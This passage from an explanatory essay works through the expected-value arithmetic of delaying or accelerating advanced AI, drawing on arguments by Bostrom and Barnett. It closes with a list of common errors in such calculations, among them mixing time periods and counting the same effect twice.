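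The third reader's choice depends on *why* f is zero. If AIs would run the future as well as humans, a pandemic that killed everyone before AI arrived would still be a vast loss, so it makes sense to hurry. But this argument holds only if AIs would also survive nearly every AI catastrophe. If more than about one in 450 of those catastrophes permanently ended civilization, f would be above the threshold and waiting would be better.

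But a reader who sets f at zero because they consider all long-run effects too uncertain to count must also leave out the background risk to the far future and the lost galaxies. Only the effects on people alive now remain, so the third reader's comparison becomes the same as the first reader's, and both would wait. Barnett argues from both near-term and long-run effects. When he relies on near-term effects alone, his case against delay requires either that the starting risk is low or that waiting brings little safety progress, and he believes both.

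Many people fall between the first two readers. One commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated how long people would wait if they accepted a 10 percent shorter life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they accepted a 50 percent shorter life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered.

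The commenter kept Bostrom's death rate. Using today's rate instead would lengthen the 8-month wait by about as much as the 10 percent sacrifice does, without assuming any concern for future generations.

### Common errors

A simple way to check a calculation is to change one input and see whether the answer changes as it should. The commenter who rebuilt Bostrom's model found that, for a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the published table gives a wait of 14.3 years when the correct figure is about 31. The table also gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 80 percent, which is a clue to the error.

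The following errors are harder to catch, because the arithmetic can be correct.

1. Mixing time periods. Suppose the future could hold 10²³ lives. Counting only lost galaxies, arriving a week sooner gains about 380 billion of them, which is 47,000 times the 8.2 million living people that the safety work saves. But with f at 0.5 percent, the safety work also gains 500 quadrillion future lives, more than a million times as many as the week does. Writing the period next to every number makes the mismatch obvious.

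2. Counting benefits without delays. The figure of 1.2 million lives for a week's acceleration assumes that AI prevents every death as soon as it arrives. If it could prevent half of them, and only half of the week's head start reached patients, the figure would be about 300,000, and safety would save 28 times as many people instead of seven. A calculation that gives a date for AI but none for the treatments has probably made this error. Safety research can have the same problem, since a new method protects nobody until companies use it.

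3. Assuming a reduction in risk instead of estimating it. If the foundation's money lowered the risk by 0.01 points instead of 0.1, it would save 820,000 people alive now, fewer than the 1.2 million that acceleration could save at most. Barnett asks supporters of delay how much it would really lower the risk, and whether something else could do as much at a lower cost. A donor can ask the same of any grant. If nobody can say what evidence would have led to a smaller number, the number is an assumption, and the donor should see what happens when it is ten times lower.

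4. Confusing total extinction with replacement. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, someone who assumes that an AI catastrophe would destroy the whole future should wait 17 years. Someone who expects AIs to carry on, and sets f at 1.5 percent, should not wait at all. The opposite mistake is to assume that AIs would always carry on. If one catastrophe in a hundred left nobody, f would be about 2.5 percent and the best wait would be about six months. To find out which assumption a calculation uses, ask who would be left to settle the galaxies.

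5. Counting the same effect twice. An f of 1.5 percent already allows for the 3 percent chance of persistence. Multiplying by 3 percent again gives 0.045 percent, which is low enough to reverse the verdict in both examples when the background risk is 0.01 percent. Double counting can also favor safety. Much of the four-point fall in risk during a year's delay would come from research done that year, so a supporter who credits the delay with all four points can't add the benefits of the research on top. It helps to write down what each number already includes before multiplying or adding anything else.
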